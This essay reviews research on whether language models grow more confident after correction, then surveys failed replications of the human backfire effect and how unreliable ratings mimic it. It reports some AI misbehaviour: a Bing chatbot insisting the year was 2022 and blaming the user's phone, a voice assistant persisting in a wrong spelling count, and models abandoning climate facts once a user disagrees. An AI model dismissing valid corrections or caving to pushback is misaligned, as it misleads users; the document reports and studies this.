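# Do Language Models Become More Confident When Corrected? Evidence, Artifacts and the Failed Replications of the Human Backfire Effect

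## What counts as growing more confident after a correction?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, generate text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. They make mistakes, and users correct them. Several research groups have measured how a correction changes a model's confidence in its first answer, and some report an increase. Most of these experiments used models from 2024 to early 2026.

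Psychologists once reported that correcting people could make them more confident in their original belief, and called this the "backfire effect". Most attempts to replicate it failed, partly because of how the original studies measured belief. The findings about language models could fail to replicate for similar reasons, so it helps to first define "more confident after a correction".

Exchanges like one with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot in February 2023 make people suspect that language models grow more confident when corrected. A user asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing, and the chatbot replied that the film was not out yet and that the date was 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, the chatbot changed the date to 12 February 2022. The user wrote that it was 2023, and the chatbot replied, "Today is 2022." When the user said their phone also showed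 2023, the chatbot suggested that the phone might have a virus. After one more objection, it wrote, "I'm very confident that today is 2022, not 2023." Willison (2023), in *Bing*, reproduced the exchange from Reddit and judged the screenshots genuine.

The chatbot in this exchange may have grown more confident each time it was corrected, but nobody measured its confidence. It wrote "very confident" in reply to a user who had just called it new and incorrect, and an emphatic sentence is a likely continuation of a quarrel. It may have been just as confident two messages earlier, when it simply wrote "Today is 2022."

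To test whether a correction makes a model more confident, an experimenter would choose one claim ("today is 2022") and measure the model's confidence in it the same way before and after the correction. They would also need to know how that confidence would have changed if the user had written something else. This last requirement is the easiest for studies to leave out.

### Subtracting the re-ask

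Suppose a model's confidence in an answer is 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. The user replies that the answer is wrong, and confidence rises to 74. In a second run from the same point, the user only repeats the question, and confidence rises to 76.

| Second message | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Challenge | 70 | 74 | +4 |
| Re-ask | 70 | 76 | +6 |

The raw change after the challenge is +4, which looks like hardening. But confidence would have risen by 6 anyway, so the challenge lowered it by 2. As a formula, with *C* for confidence in the original claim:

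$$\text{effect of challenge} = (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})_{\text{challenge}} - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})_{\text{re-ask}}$$

**Entrenchment** is a rise in confidence in the original claim after a challenge, beyond the change without one. So the raw change has to be upward and the difference of differences has to be positive. (If confidence falls by 2 after a challenge and by 6 after a re-ask, the formula gives +4, but the challenge has only slowed a decline.)

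With a model, both branches can start from an identical conversation, in which case the two "before" terms cancel and the effect is 74 minus 76. This is impossible with people, because someone who has heard a correction can't return to their earlier state. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) therefore recommends randomly assigning people to a correction or a control condition and measuring both groups before and after. Its definition of backfire is looser than the one above, because a rise in belief relative to either a pre-correction baseline or a no-correction baseline is enough.

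In at least some models, the drift in confidence after an empty turn is large enough to matter. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, had models guess a secret city from a series of hints, then replaced one hint with filler that contained no information (a question asking whether this was a valid hint, and the answer "Yes"). On one common measure, confidence rose 11.75 points after the filler in Llama 3.1 8B and 14.61 points in Qwen2.5-72B. A genuine hint in the same slot raised the Llama model's confidence by 9.69 points. A before-and-after comparison would put the hint's effect at almost ten points, but subtracting the rise after filler leaves about minus two. In a second game, modelled on twenty questions, filler turns lowered the same measure by 3.91 points on average, so the drift measured in one experiment can't be used to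 adjust the results of another.

A second case involves actual corrections. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions and varied only the user's second message. A score computed from the model's token probabilities rose by 0.09 after the user called the answer wrong and gave the right one, and by 0.14 after the user simply asked again. Here too, the raw rise becomes a fall, of 0.05, once the rise from re-asking is subtracted.

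Two details of that experiment limit what we can conclude from the -0.05. The score measures confidence in the model's current answer, and after the correction 65 of the 200 answers had switched from wrong to right. Part of the 0.09 is therefore confidence in new answers, whereas entrenchment concerns the old ones. The re-ask was also less neutral than it sounds, because it included the instruction "Do not change your answer unless you are sure you were wrong." Tran also tried a shorter re-ask ("Again, briefly."). The model's stated confidence fell by 0.15 after the correction, by 0.10 after the long re-ask and by 0.01 after the short one. The correction therefore lowered stated confidence by 0.05 relative to the long re-ask, or by 0.14 relative to the short one.

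*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) applies the same subtraction to a related problem, using a neutral user turn as the baseline for turns that express a cognitive bias. It also adjusts for differences in sentiment, assertiveness and word count between the neutral and biased messages. A challenge is likewise usually longer and sharper than a re-ask, so without such an adjustment the subtraction gives the effect of the whole message, including its tone.

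Some papers use the word "backfire" without making this subtraction. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) asked four models to rate health claims on a seven-point scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", showed them a conflicting claim, and asked again. Their score is the shift towards the conflicting claim, divided by the strength of the source and the evidence. A positive score counts as persuasion, a score near zero as immunity, and a negative score as backfire. The formula doesn't subtract how far the stance would have moved without the conflicting claim, so a negative score corresponds to the +4 in the table, not the -2. The score also measures a change in stance, which doesn't necessarily match a change in confidence.

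### Four outcomes that resemble entrenchment

**Persistence** means keeping the original answer after a challenge, whatever happens to confidence. In a video from September 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode said "seventeen" has three e's, spelled the word correctly, and kept its answer through repeated corrections, ending with "No, it's still three." The video doesn't show whether its confidence rose, fell or stayed the same. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's explanation that the voice mode was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, not GPT-6.

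A model can persist in an answer it has very little confidence in. Tran collected 81 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B that had stayed wrong after one re-ask. Re-asking up to the tenth turn fixed three of them. When the user's next message instead allowed the model to abstain if it was not confident, it abstained on 94% of these questions. It also abstained on 62% of the questions it had been getting right, so it was quick to abstain in general. *Feedback Friction* (2025), which examined why models fail to take up feedback over repeated attempts, provides further support. It found that high initial confidence predicted neither worse final performance nor smaller improvement.

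Confidence can also fall too little. Someone whose confidence drops from 70 to 65 after a good correction has moved in the right direction, but not far enough. Psychologists describe a related phenomenon, the continued influence effect, in which people keep using misinformation in their reasoning after a credible correction. Swire-Thompson and colleagues distinguish it from backfire because belief still moves in the intended direction.

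"Too small" needs a standard, and Bayes' rule supplies one. For a yes-or-no question, where *H* is "the answer is right" and *E* is the challenge, it is:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The new odds equal the old odds times a factor, which is the probability of the challenge when the answer is right divided by its probability when the answer is wrong. A confidence of 70% is odds of 7 to 3. If users object twice as often to wrong answers as to right ones, the factor is one half, so the new odds are 7 to 6 and confidence should drop to about 54%. A drop to 65% would then be too small. If users are equally likely to repeat a question whether the answer was right or wrong, the factor is 1 and repeating the question should not change confidence. By that standard, the rise from 70% to 76% in the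 worked example is also a fault in the model, but the challenge did not cause it.

Entrenchment is an increase in confidence after a correction, so a model can be overconfident without becoming entrenched. A model that states 95% confidence and is right 60% of the time is overconfident, but it shows no entrenchment if it stays at 95% after every challenge. The same model can also be overconfident on one task and underconfident on another. In the twenty-questions game of Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B guessed right about 25% of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 58 points on average, nearly always because it was too high. On Tran's trivia questions, it was right 59% of the time but stated an average confidence of only 28%. Qi and Lerman use "overconfidence" differently, to mean stated confidence that exceeds the certainty implied by the model's internal probabilities,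 whether or not the answer is true.

The last outcome, giving in, is the opposite of persistence and is the one that news outlets cover. A study by UNESCO and University College London tested up to 33 leading models in 13 languages on climate science and found that they often dropped established facts as soon as a user disagreed, according to a UN report carried by allAfrica (2026). *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the models had answered 90% of neutral questions correctly.

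*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) measures capitulation strictly, as the share of initially right answers for which the model commits to a wrong answer after pushback. It counts "abandons" separately. Dropping a *wrong* answer is different, since that is what a correction is for. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) distinguishes dropping a wrong answer from dropping a right one, and tests whether an internal signal that separates kept from corrected wrong answers also separates kept from dropped right ones. A study that reports only how often answers change mixes the two cases and does not show what happened to confidence in the answers that stayed the same.

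### How to read a model's confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model to state it in words or numbers, which is called **verbalized confidence**. Zhang and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, in one version with step-by-step reasoning first and in another without it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its own earlier answer and offers ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale. The method works with any chatbot, but a coarse scale can hide the effect. With those ten labels, 70, 74 and 76 would normally all become "Very good chance", so the worked example above would show no change.

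**Token probability** measures confidence without asking the model to report it. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Tran averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, then converts the average back into a probability. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the result is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. Averaging keeps answers from scoring low merely because they are long. However, the score measures how predictable the wording was, and it can be high because the model is repeating its own earlier wording.

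A **forced true/false judgment**, which researchers write as P(True), lies between these two. The experimenter shows the model a question and a proposed answer, allows only "A" for true or "B" for false, and records the probability of "A". This measure rose after the filler turns in the city game. It is useful for studying entrenchment because the experimenter chooses the proposed answer, and so can keep measuring confidence in the original claim even after the model has switched to another.

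The fourth method uses a **classifier on internal activations**, often called a probe. Activations are the numbers a model's layers compute while it processes text, and researchers can train a probe to predict from them whether an answer is correct. Tran trained one on first answers only, froze it, and applied it after the user's second message, so any change in its output came from the activations and not from retraining. Probes require access to the model's internals, and token probabilities require access to at least its output scores, which is why Qi and Lerman could analyse internal certainty in only two of their four models.

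(A further option is to put the same question many times and count how often the same answer comes back. Zhang and colleagues call this self-consistency and give 20 samples as an example.)

These measures can disagree about the same conversation, which makes "the model became more confident" an incomplete statement until it names one of them.

Here "belief" means the confidence that a named measure assigns to a stated claim at a given point in a conversation. Bayes' rule applies to any set of numbers that behave like probabilities, so using it does not require a view on whether a mental state underlies them. Researchers and commentators differ on that question. Willison wrote of the Bing episode that language models have no concept of truth. Tran calls the probe's output a "persistence readout" and makes no claim about a psychological state. Others speak of what a model knows. Under the definition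 used here, anyone who says that Bing's belief that the year was 2022 grew stronger is predicting that one of these measures would have risen between "Today is 2022" and "I'm very confident", and by more than if the user had simply asked for the date again.

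## What happened when the human backfire effect was retested?

The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made the backfire effect famous with a few experiments on undergraduates at a Catholic university in the Midwest. The students read mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim. Some students, chosen at random, read a version that also included a correction. All of them then rated their agreement with the claim on a five-point scale.

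The best-known of these experiments, from autumn 2005, was about weapons of mass destruction (WMD) in Iraq. As Nyhan and Reifler reported in *When Corrections Fail* (2010), 130 students read about a speech in which President Bush warned that Saddam Hussein might pass weapons to terrorists. Some also read a correction describing the Duelfer Report, a US government report which found that Iraq had no stockpiles and no active weapons programme when it was invaded. Among conservatives, 32% of those who read no correction agreed that Iraq had had WMD, compared with 64% of those who read the correction. Among everyone else, the figures were 22% and 13%.

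So the corrected conservatives were more convinced than *other* conservatives who had read the same article without the correction. Nyhan and Reifler measured each student only once, because a first rating might anchor the second. Their uncorrected group serves as a baseline, as a re-ask does for a language model, but with one rating per student we can't tell whether any individual's belief went up. The two groups also had only 33 conservatives in total, so four or five extra people agreeing would produce the whole gap.

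To estimate how the correction's effect varied with politics, they fitted this equation:

$$\text{belief} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{correction} + \beta_2\,\text{ideology} + \beta_3\,(\text{correction} \times \text{ideology}) + \beta_4\,\text{knowledge}$$

Here "correction" is 1 for students who read the correction and 0 for the rest, and ideology runs from -3 (strongly liberal) to 3 (strongly conservative). The correction's effect on a student is $\beta_1 + \beta_3 \times \text{ideology}$. If that sum is positive for people already inclined to believe the claim, the correction has backfired. In the 2005 data, the sum was significantly above zero for students right of centre.

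In spring 2006, Nyhan and Reifler repeated the WMD experiment on 197 students, with a simpler article and a simpler question, and $\beta_3$ was negative. This time the correction made conservatives *less* likely to believe that Iraq had had the weapons. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that conservatives might have stopped basing the case for war on WMD, as the Bush administration had, or that they now cared less about Iraq. They also thought the simpler question might have made it harder to argue against the correction.

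They then looked for the effect among students who called Iraq the country's most important problem. Of these 34 students, eight were right of centre, and Nyhan and Reifler conceded that the analysis "pushes the data to the limit". The estimated effect on conservatives who put Iraq first was in the backfire direction but just missed significance even at the lenient 10% level. The same analysis produced a significant backfire among liberals who did not put Iraq first, which nobody had predicted and which was not clear in the raw data. Swire-Thompson and colleagues later described the conservatives who put Iraq first as a case of backfire, which is more than the estimate supports.

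The 2006 round yielded one clear backfire, on taxes. Among 60 conservatives, 67% of those who read a correction agreed that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue, compared with 36% of those who did not read one. In an experiment on stem cell research, the correction did not change liberals' beliefs, but it did not backfire either. An experiment on a claim from Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11* found nothing notable. Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, counts two backfires in five experiments.

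### Why a correction might backfire

Nyhan and Reifler attributed the effect to people defending their worldview. A reader who encounters an unwelcome fact looks for reasons to reject it. If the reader finds some, they have more arguments for the original belief in mind than before, and so report a stronger belief.

They considered a simpler explanation, that conservatives distrust the press, but rejected it because distrust should lead people to ignore a correction, not to move the other way. This reasoning is too hasty, because a message from a source you think is usually wrong can be evidence for the opposite. In 2006 they also labelled the articles as coming from either the *New York Times* or FoxNews.com. The label made no detectable difference, though they acknowledged that a changed title at the top of the page may have been too subtle.

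The second explanation, **familiarity**, is unrelated to politics. A correction such as "eating apricot seeds does not cure cancer" repeats the association between apricot seeds and curing cancer. People tend to rate statements they have met before as truer, an effect that psychologists call the illusory truth effect and that is well established when the repetition comes without a correction. Schwarz, Newman and Leach (2017), in *Making the truth stick & the myths fade*, argue that it can also undermine corrections, because thoughts that are easy to process feel true. They argue that an article that lists myths next to facts may therefore reinforce the myths.

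In this account, remembering that a claim was false requires recalling the occasion when you learned that. This kind of memory fades faster than the vague sense of having heard the claim before, so a correction could work at first and backfire a week later.

The two accounts called for different tests. Worldview backfire should appear among people with strong views on divisive issues. Familiarity backfire could happen to anyone, but it should be strongest after a delay, in older people (whose recollection is weaker), after corrections that give no reasons, and for claims the audience had never heard.

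### Retests on political beliefs

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter were graduate students when the 2010 paper appeared, and they expected to find more backfire. They showed people misleading statements by politicians of both parties, with or without a correction. In an interview with Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, they said they had run the experiments at the height of the presidential primaries and picked the most controversial people and statements they could find. By then they had tested 8,100 people on 36 issues and seen backfire on only one, weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. That effect disappeared when they replaced a convoluted survey question with a simpler one.

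The wording of the original question suggests how this could happen. In 2005, Nyhan and Reifler asked students whether they agreed that Iraq had a weapons programme and large stockpiles, but that Saddam Hussein managed to hide or destroy the weapons just before US forces arrived. A conservative who accepted that nobody had found any weapons could agree with this statement more as a result, since it explains why. This may not be what happened, but a rise in agreement with a compound statement doesn't show which part of it people came to believe.

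*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016), the final version of the study, covers five experiments, more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, and reports that no correction triggered backfire. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections significantly improved accuracy on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Critics objected that some corrections addressed what a politician had implied rather than what they had literally said. For example, Hillary Clinton had spoken of an "epidemic of gun violence", and the correction was that gun violence had halved in twenty years. Wood replied that he and Porter had tested literal corrections separately and found no difference.

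Porter suggested that the Iraq war might have been uniquely able to produce backfire. If so, the 2010 result was real but is weak evidence about corrections in general.

A second apparent backfire involved the flu vaccine. Nyhan and Reifler (2015) found that 43% of Americans believed the vaccine could give you flu, and tested a correction adapted from the US public health agency's website. The British Psychological Society reports that the sample was 822 adults, about a quarter of them unduly worried about side effects. The correction reduced belief in the myth, but it also reduced the most worried people's intention to get vaccinated. The backfire was only in their intentions, since their confidence in the false claim had not risen. Haglin (2017), in *The Limitations of the Backfire Effect*, repeated the intervention within a larger survey on flu vaccines and did not reproduce the backfire.

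Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, widened the question from corrections to any evidence against a person's view. They ran three experiments:

- **Gun control.** They showed 2,122 people, a nationally representative sample, graphs from an invented research article on whether gun laws reduce deaths. This was in June 2016, about ten days after the Orlando mass shooting. Graphs suggesting that the laws don't work lowered support for stricter laws by 7 or 8 percentage points among people who had favoured them. Most other effects were close to zero.
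- **Minimum wage.** They showed 1,170 people pairs of videos. Compared with seeing one video from each side, seeing two against an increase lowered the wage that supporters preferred by $1.70. Seeing two in favour raised the wage that opponents preferred by about $0.60, a less certain result.
- **Death penalty.** They gave 683 people pairs of research reports adapted from a famous 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. In that experiment, supporters and opponents of capital punishment had read the same mixed evidence and reported moving further apart. Guess and Coppock found that swapping two reports against a deterrent effect for two in favour raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among supporters and opponents alike.

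Of 24 estimated effects, 23 pointed in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. The exception was a small and very uncertain rise in support for gun control policies among supporters who saw evidence against those policies. Several estimates come from the same people answering different questions, so the pattern is weaker evidence than 23 independent results would be, but it is still nothing like what backfire would produce.

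Guess and Coppock also explain why no experiment of this kind can rule out backfire. Researchers can't observe the same person both with and without the message, so they compare group averages, and an average can move in the right direction even if a few people moved the wrong way. If some people did, opinions should spread out more after the message. The gun control and death penalty experiments showed no reliable increase in spread. The minimum wage experiment showed one in some comparisons, but this could also happen if everyone moved the right way by different amounts.

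Nyhan and Reifler joined Porter and Wood to run two experiments during the 2016 US presidential campaign. They tested fact-checks of claims Donald Trump made in his convention speech and in a debate. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues report that the fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on attitudes towards Trump.

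Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017) found the same split in a separate experiment, *Processing political misinformation*. They had 1,776 Americans rate their belief in statements by Trump from 0 to 10, before and after learning whether the statements were true. Trump's Republican supporters lowered their belief in the false statements but did not change how they planned to vote. Researchers who measured only support for Trump might have concluded that his supporters had rejected the facts.

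Later studies from around the 2020 and 2022 elections had similar results. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues (including Nyhan and Reifler) found that even Trump supporters changed their views about supposed election fraud when randomly assigned to see fact-checks.

### Retests on familiar myths

The evidence for familiarity backfire was thin from the start. Its most cited source is an unpublished 2007 manuscript by Ian Skurnik and colleagues, who gave people a flyer that set myths about the flu vaccine beside the facts. Half an hour later, readers misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts, and they viewed the vaccine less favourably than people who had seen no flyer. Other researchers can't properly assess the result without a published paper. Swire-Thompson and colleagues also point out that vaccines are politically charged, so worldview could have caused the result just as well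 as familiarity.

Cameron and colleagues (2013) tested the same flyer against other formats, measuring people's knowledge beforehand and again a week later. Every format reduced misconceptions. The myths-and-facts format did best, and a version that avoided repeating the myths did worst, the opposite of what the familiarity account predicts.

Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017) then looked for a backfire effect under conditions where recollection should be weakest. They corrected common myths, sometimes with very little explanation, tested both older and younger adults, and measured belief up to three weeks later. Belief in the myths stayed below its starting level throughout.

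The remaining case was claims that people have never heard. A first encounter increases familiarity the most, and a correction might also suggest that somebody believes the claim. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) tested this in three experiments with 1,718 people. The researchers used a separate group's familiarity ratings to choose obscure claims, half of them false. One of the true claims was that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn. Some participants saw only the claims, some saw only fact-checks with a bare "TRUE" or "FALSE" tag, some saw both, and a control group saw neither.

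A week later, participants answered questions that indirectly tested whether they were relying on the claims, and then rated the claims. The ratings came last because reading the claims to rate them would have made them familiar to the control group too. If familiarity backfire exists, people who had seen only the fact-check should have relied on the false claims more than people who had never seen them. Results varied somewhat between experiments, and the first experiment had too few participants for its design, but overall the results were substantial evidence against the effect.

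The best published evidence for familiarity backfire came from Pluviano and colleagues (2017), who randomly assigned 120 people in Italy and the UK to four groups. One read vaccine myths paired with facts, one saw a chart comparing the risks of diseases and vaccines, one saw photographs of sick children, and a control group read unrelated health advice. After a week, the myths-and-facts group believed more strongly than the control group that vaccines have serious side effects and cause autism, and was less willing to vaccinate. The same team found a similar pattern in 60 parents in 2019. But in the first study the photographs also backfired, even though they repeated no myths, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. Pluviano and colleagues had also collected answers before the intervention but left them out of the analysis.

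Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated the 2017 study with 380 people in the UK, using the original materials. They added a group that saw only the myths, labelled as myths, because this should be the most likely to backfire. They measured belief before the intervention, straight afterwards and a week later, and asked seven questions about each outcome instead of one, because answers to a single question are noisy. None of the interventions backfired, compared with either the control group or people's own starting point, and the myths-and-facts format reduced misconceptions.

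The new sample, unlike the original, had no Italians, who may have been unusually sceptical of vaccines in 2016, when Italy was debating whether to make them compulsory. According to The Communication Initiative's *Correcting Vaccine Misinformation*, the replication team suggested that this might explain the different results, or that the original result could have been a false positive from a small sample. A false positive seems more likely to be the main reason, because many other studies had already tested for familiarity backfire without finding it.

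### What survives

Autry and Duarte still see a case for backfire when a denial concerns something nobody has suggested. They argue that earlier experiments used denials that made sense to the reader, either because the claim was well known or because a "FALSE" tag showed what was in dispute. An unprompted denial, such as "the car was not blue", takes more effort to process and might fix the idea of a blue car in memory. In their first experiment, people who read only such a denial relied on the denied detail more than people who had read nothing about it. However, that experiment used a single story, and the effect was no longer significant in a second experiment with more varied material.

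Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, suspected that the effect arose because these denials were odd. Writers don't usually mention that a table is "not square" without a reason, so a reader may infer that someone had grounds to think it was. The researchers wrote more natural news reports and ran three experiments with 1,156 people in total. In one report, a football club drops its star player from an important match, and the chairman says that this is *not* because of a failed drug test. Participants answered open questions, such as how the situation could be avoided in future, and the researchers looked for answers that relied on the drug story.

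Denials did not increase reliance on the false explanation, either immediately or after a week. In the third experiment, the researchers chose scenarios in which readers would doubt the correction, and it backfired in the open-ended answers but not on rating scales.

This is probably the most promising lead left, but it is weak evidence that corrections harden beliefs. Participants in that experiment had never encountered the false claim before the denial, so they had no belief to harden. The denial may have given them a new suspicion, which is a sensible response to a club chairman they don't trust. The two measures may also measure different things. Someone can mention drug testing in an open answer because the idea is on their mind, then give it a low rating when asked directly whether it is true.

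Swire-Thompson and colleagues list other findings of backfire that nobody has fully explained away, for example among Republicans reading about climate change and among politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin reading about "death panels", a false claim about US health reform. Nearly all of these findings concern subgroups, and the subgroup differs from study to study. So does the outcome, which may be belief, intentions or answers to inference questions. With so many possible subgroups and outcomes, we would expect researchers to find some apparent backfire by chance even if corrections never caused it.

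By 2021, Nyhan had concluded that backfire effects are "extremely rare in practice" and do not explain why false beliefs last. He had never claimed that they did, and he blames later accounts for treating two results as a general rule. He argues instead that corrections work but wear off, while politicians and partisan media keep repeating the false claim. After Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, belief that he was born in the United States rose, but by 2012 it had returned to its earlier level. Many people also never see a correction. Around the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read an untrustworthy website's article that fact-checkers had examined also read the fact-check.

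The fading of a correction's effect can look like backfire if researchers compare belief only right after the correction and again later. Belief recovers between those two measurements, but it doesn't rise above its level before the correction. Ecker and colleagues say in their vaccine replication that many studies cited as evidence of familiarity backfire show only this recovery.

The most recent test is *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (Wack, Allan and colleagues, June 2026). The researchers showed 680 people in the United States, France and South Africa real posts about the 2024 Paris Olympics, including claims about transgender athletes and security threats, and followed up with them after the Games. They had predicted a small backfire effect because the topics touched on identity and politics, but the difference they found, 0.048 standard deviations,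 was too small to count as evidence of one. But people who had seen the fact-checks were slightly more likely, by 0.125 standard deviations, to think that *others* in their country would believe the false claims.

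## How can unreliable answers look like backfire?

Suppose you ask someone to rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly they believe that Marmite consists mostly of meat, and ask again three weeks later. The two ratings will often differ even if the person has heard nothing about Marmite in the meantime. They may have guessed, misread the scale or never had an opinion. If they read a correction after the first rating and the second rating happens to be higher, the result looks like backfire.

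**Test-retest reliability** measures how steady such ratings are. It is the correlation, *r*, between two measurements of the same thing with no intervention between them. If the errors in the two ratings are independent and equally large, *r* is also the share of the variation between people that comes from real differences in belief. An *r* of 0.40 would then mean that 40% of the variation comes from real differences and 60% from noise.

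This noise moves extreme ratings in a predictable direction. The people who rate a claim at 1 include some who firmly disbelieve it, and others who would usually say 3 or 4 but happened to go low that day. Next time, many of those others will go back to 3 or 4, so the average of the whole group rises. This is **regression to the mean**. If the overall average and spread of ratings stay the same, its expected size is:

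$$\text{expected retest} = \text{mean} + r \times (\text{first score} - \text{mean})$$

If a claim has a mean rating of 5 and *r* = 0.40, people who first rated it 1 have an expected second rating of 5 + 0.40 × (1 − 5) = 3.4. If they read a correction that lowers belief by 1.5, their expected second rating is 1.9. Their average rating nearly doubles even though the correction worked. With *r* = 0.85, their expected second rating after the same correction is 0.1, so the drop in belief is visible.

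| First score | Reliability | Expected retest, no correction | Expected retest, corrected | Apparent change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 | 3.4 | 1.9 | +0.9 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.6 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 6.6 | 5.1 | −3.9 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 8.4 | 6.9 | −2.1 |

Among people who start at 9, regression makes the correction look more effective than it is and can hide a real backfire. If the correction raised their belief by 1.5, their expected second rating would be 9.9 with *r* = 0.85, but only 8.1 with *r* = 0.40, which looks like a fall. An unreliable question can therefore hide real backfire among people who believe a claim, the group the worldview account is about. It can also produce false backfire among people who doubt the claim.

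Across the whole group, rises among people who started low and falls among people who started high cancel out, so regression to the mean doesn't distort a before-and-after comparison of group averages. It does distort the comparison when researchers select people by their starting belief, as Horne and colleagues did in a 2015 experiment on vaccine attitudes. According to a 2020 review by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, the participants least favourable to vaccines moved most in the intended direction, while the most favourable ones backfired. Horne and colleagues attributed the backfire to regression to the mean.

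Noise can also look like backfire when researchers count the people whose ratings rose. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5, and a correction lowers everyone's belief by 1.5. About 29% of people will still give a higher rating the second time if the correlation between the two ratings (*r*) is 0.40, and about 14% will if it is 0.85.

### Reliability in the backfire studies

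Few misinformation studies had reported the reliability of their measures, so the 2020 review used a proxy, the number of questions behind each measure, since single answers are noisy. Single-question measures accounted for 81% of the reported backfire effects. They showed backfire in 37% of cases, against 8% for measures with several questions. (With 72 measures in total, that works out at about 13 of 35 against 3 of 37.)

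This comparison suggests that noise is responsible, but there are other possible explanations. Averaging several claims could hide a real backfire on one of them, and researchers who write longer questionnaires may also be more careful in other ways.

Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, measured reliability directly. They ran two nearly identical experiments, which 388 and 532 Americans completed. Participants rated 21 false claims and 21 true ones from 0 to 10. The false claims ranged from obscure ones about Marmite to politically important ones, such as the claim that the gender pay gap comes from paying women less for the same job. Right after each rating, the correction group learned whether the claim was true and saw a short explanation with a reputable source. The control group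 received no feedback. Three weeks later, everyone rated the claims again.

The control group did two jobs here. The correlation between its two ratings gave the reliability of each claim, and its rises in belief showed how often ratings go up without any correction. (In the first experiment the researchers recruited the two groups at different times, but in the second they assigned people at random.)

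The researchers counted only a rise of two or more points as an increase in belief, since a one-point rise could just be someone wavering between 7 and 8. In the first experiment, an average of 12.7% of corrected people showed such a rise on a given false claim, compared with 24.0% of uncorrected people. In the second, the averages were 14.1% and 24.8%. (The paper prints these last two figures in reverse, but its wording and test statistic show that the control group had the higher rate.) On some claims, belief increased in about a third of the corrected people, which could easily have been reported as backfire if there had been no control group. But no claim in either experiment had a significantly higher rate of increase in the correction group than in the control group.

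Repetition seems to have raised belief slightly in the control group, so comparing the two groups' later ratings could miss a real familiarity backfire of the same size. Swire-Thompson and colleagues therefore also compared the corrected group's later ratings with the control group's *first* ratings, which repetition could not have affected. Corrected people still believed the false claims much less than the controls had at first.

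How often belief rose after a correction varied a lot from claim to claim. It rose more often on claims with less reliable ratings, and the correlation between reliability and the rate of increase was −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second. The perceived importance of a claim did not predict the rate, and strong initial belief did not make a rise more likely. In the second experiment, belief rose most often on the claims people believed least, which is what regression to the mean predicts and the opposite of what the worldview account predicts.

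### What the correlations leave open

These correlations are each calculated from 21 claims, so they are imprecise. A rough 95% interval for the correlation of −0.61 is −0.2 to −0.8.

They also don't show why some claims had unreliable ratings. The question may have been poor, or people may have had no settled view for it to measure, in which case the ratings would accurately reflect unstable beliefs. Swire-Thompson and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and suggest separating them by asking several questions about the same belief and asking people how well-formed they think their view is.

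Familiarity is harder to rule out. Unfamiliar claims had less reliable ratings (familiarity and reliability correlated at 0.76), and belief in them also rose more often after a correction. In the second experiment, familiarity predicted these rises better than reliability did (−0.82 against −0.73). When the researchers added familiarity to a regression that already included reliability, it explained no extra variance in the first experiment and about 7% in the second. But this procedure credits any variance that both predictors explain to the one entered first, so reliability might have added little if familiarity had been entered first.

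The same problem applies to the claims for which belief rose most with repetition in the control group. Belief in these claims also rose more often after a correction, and their ratings were unreliable too. So repetition may still raise belief a little when it occurs within a correction, though the correction usually outweighs it. I think the case against backfire in these experiments depends mainly on the comparison with the control group, and the correlations are better read as a plausible explanation for why earlier studies disagreed.

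### Searching through subgroups

Regression to the mean can't explain the original result on Iraqi weapons, because Nyhan and Reifler measured each student only once, so there was no earlier score to regress from. In a design like theirs, noise produces chance differences between the corrected and uncorrected groups, and these differences are largest when the groups are small.

If a correction does nothing, a test at the usual 5% level will still come out significant one time in twenty. Half of those false alarms will point towards backfire, so each test has a 2.5% chance of producing a false one. For *k* independent tests, the chance of at least one is:

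$$P(\text{at least one false backfire}) = 1 - 0.975^k$$

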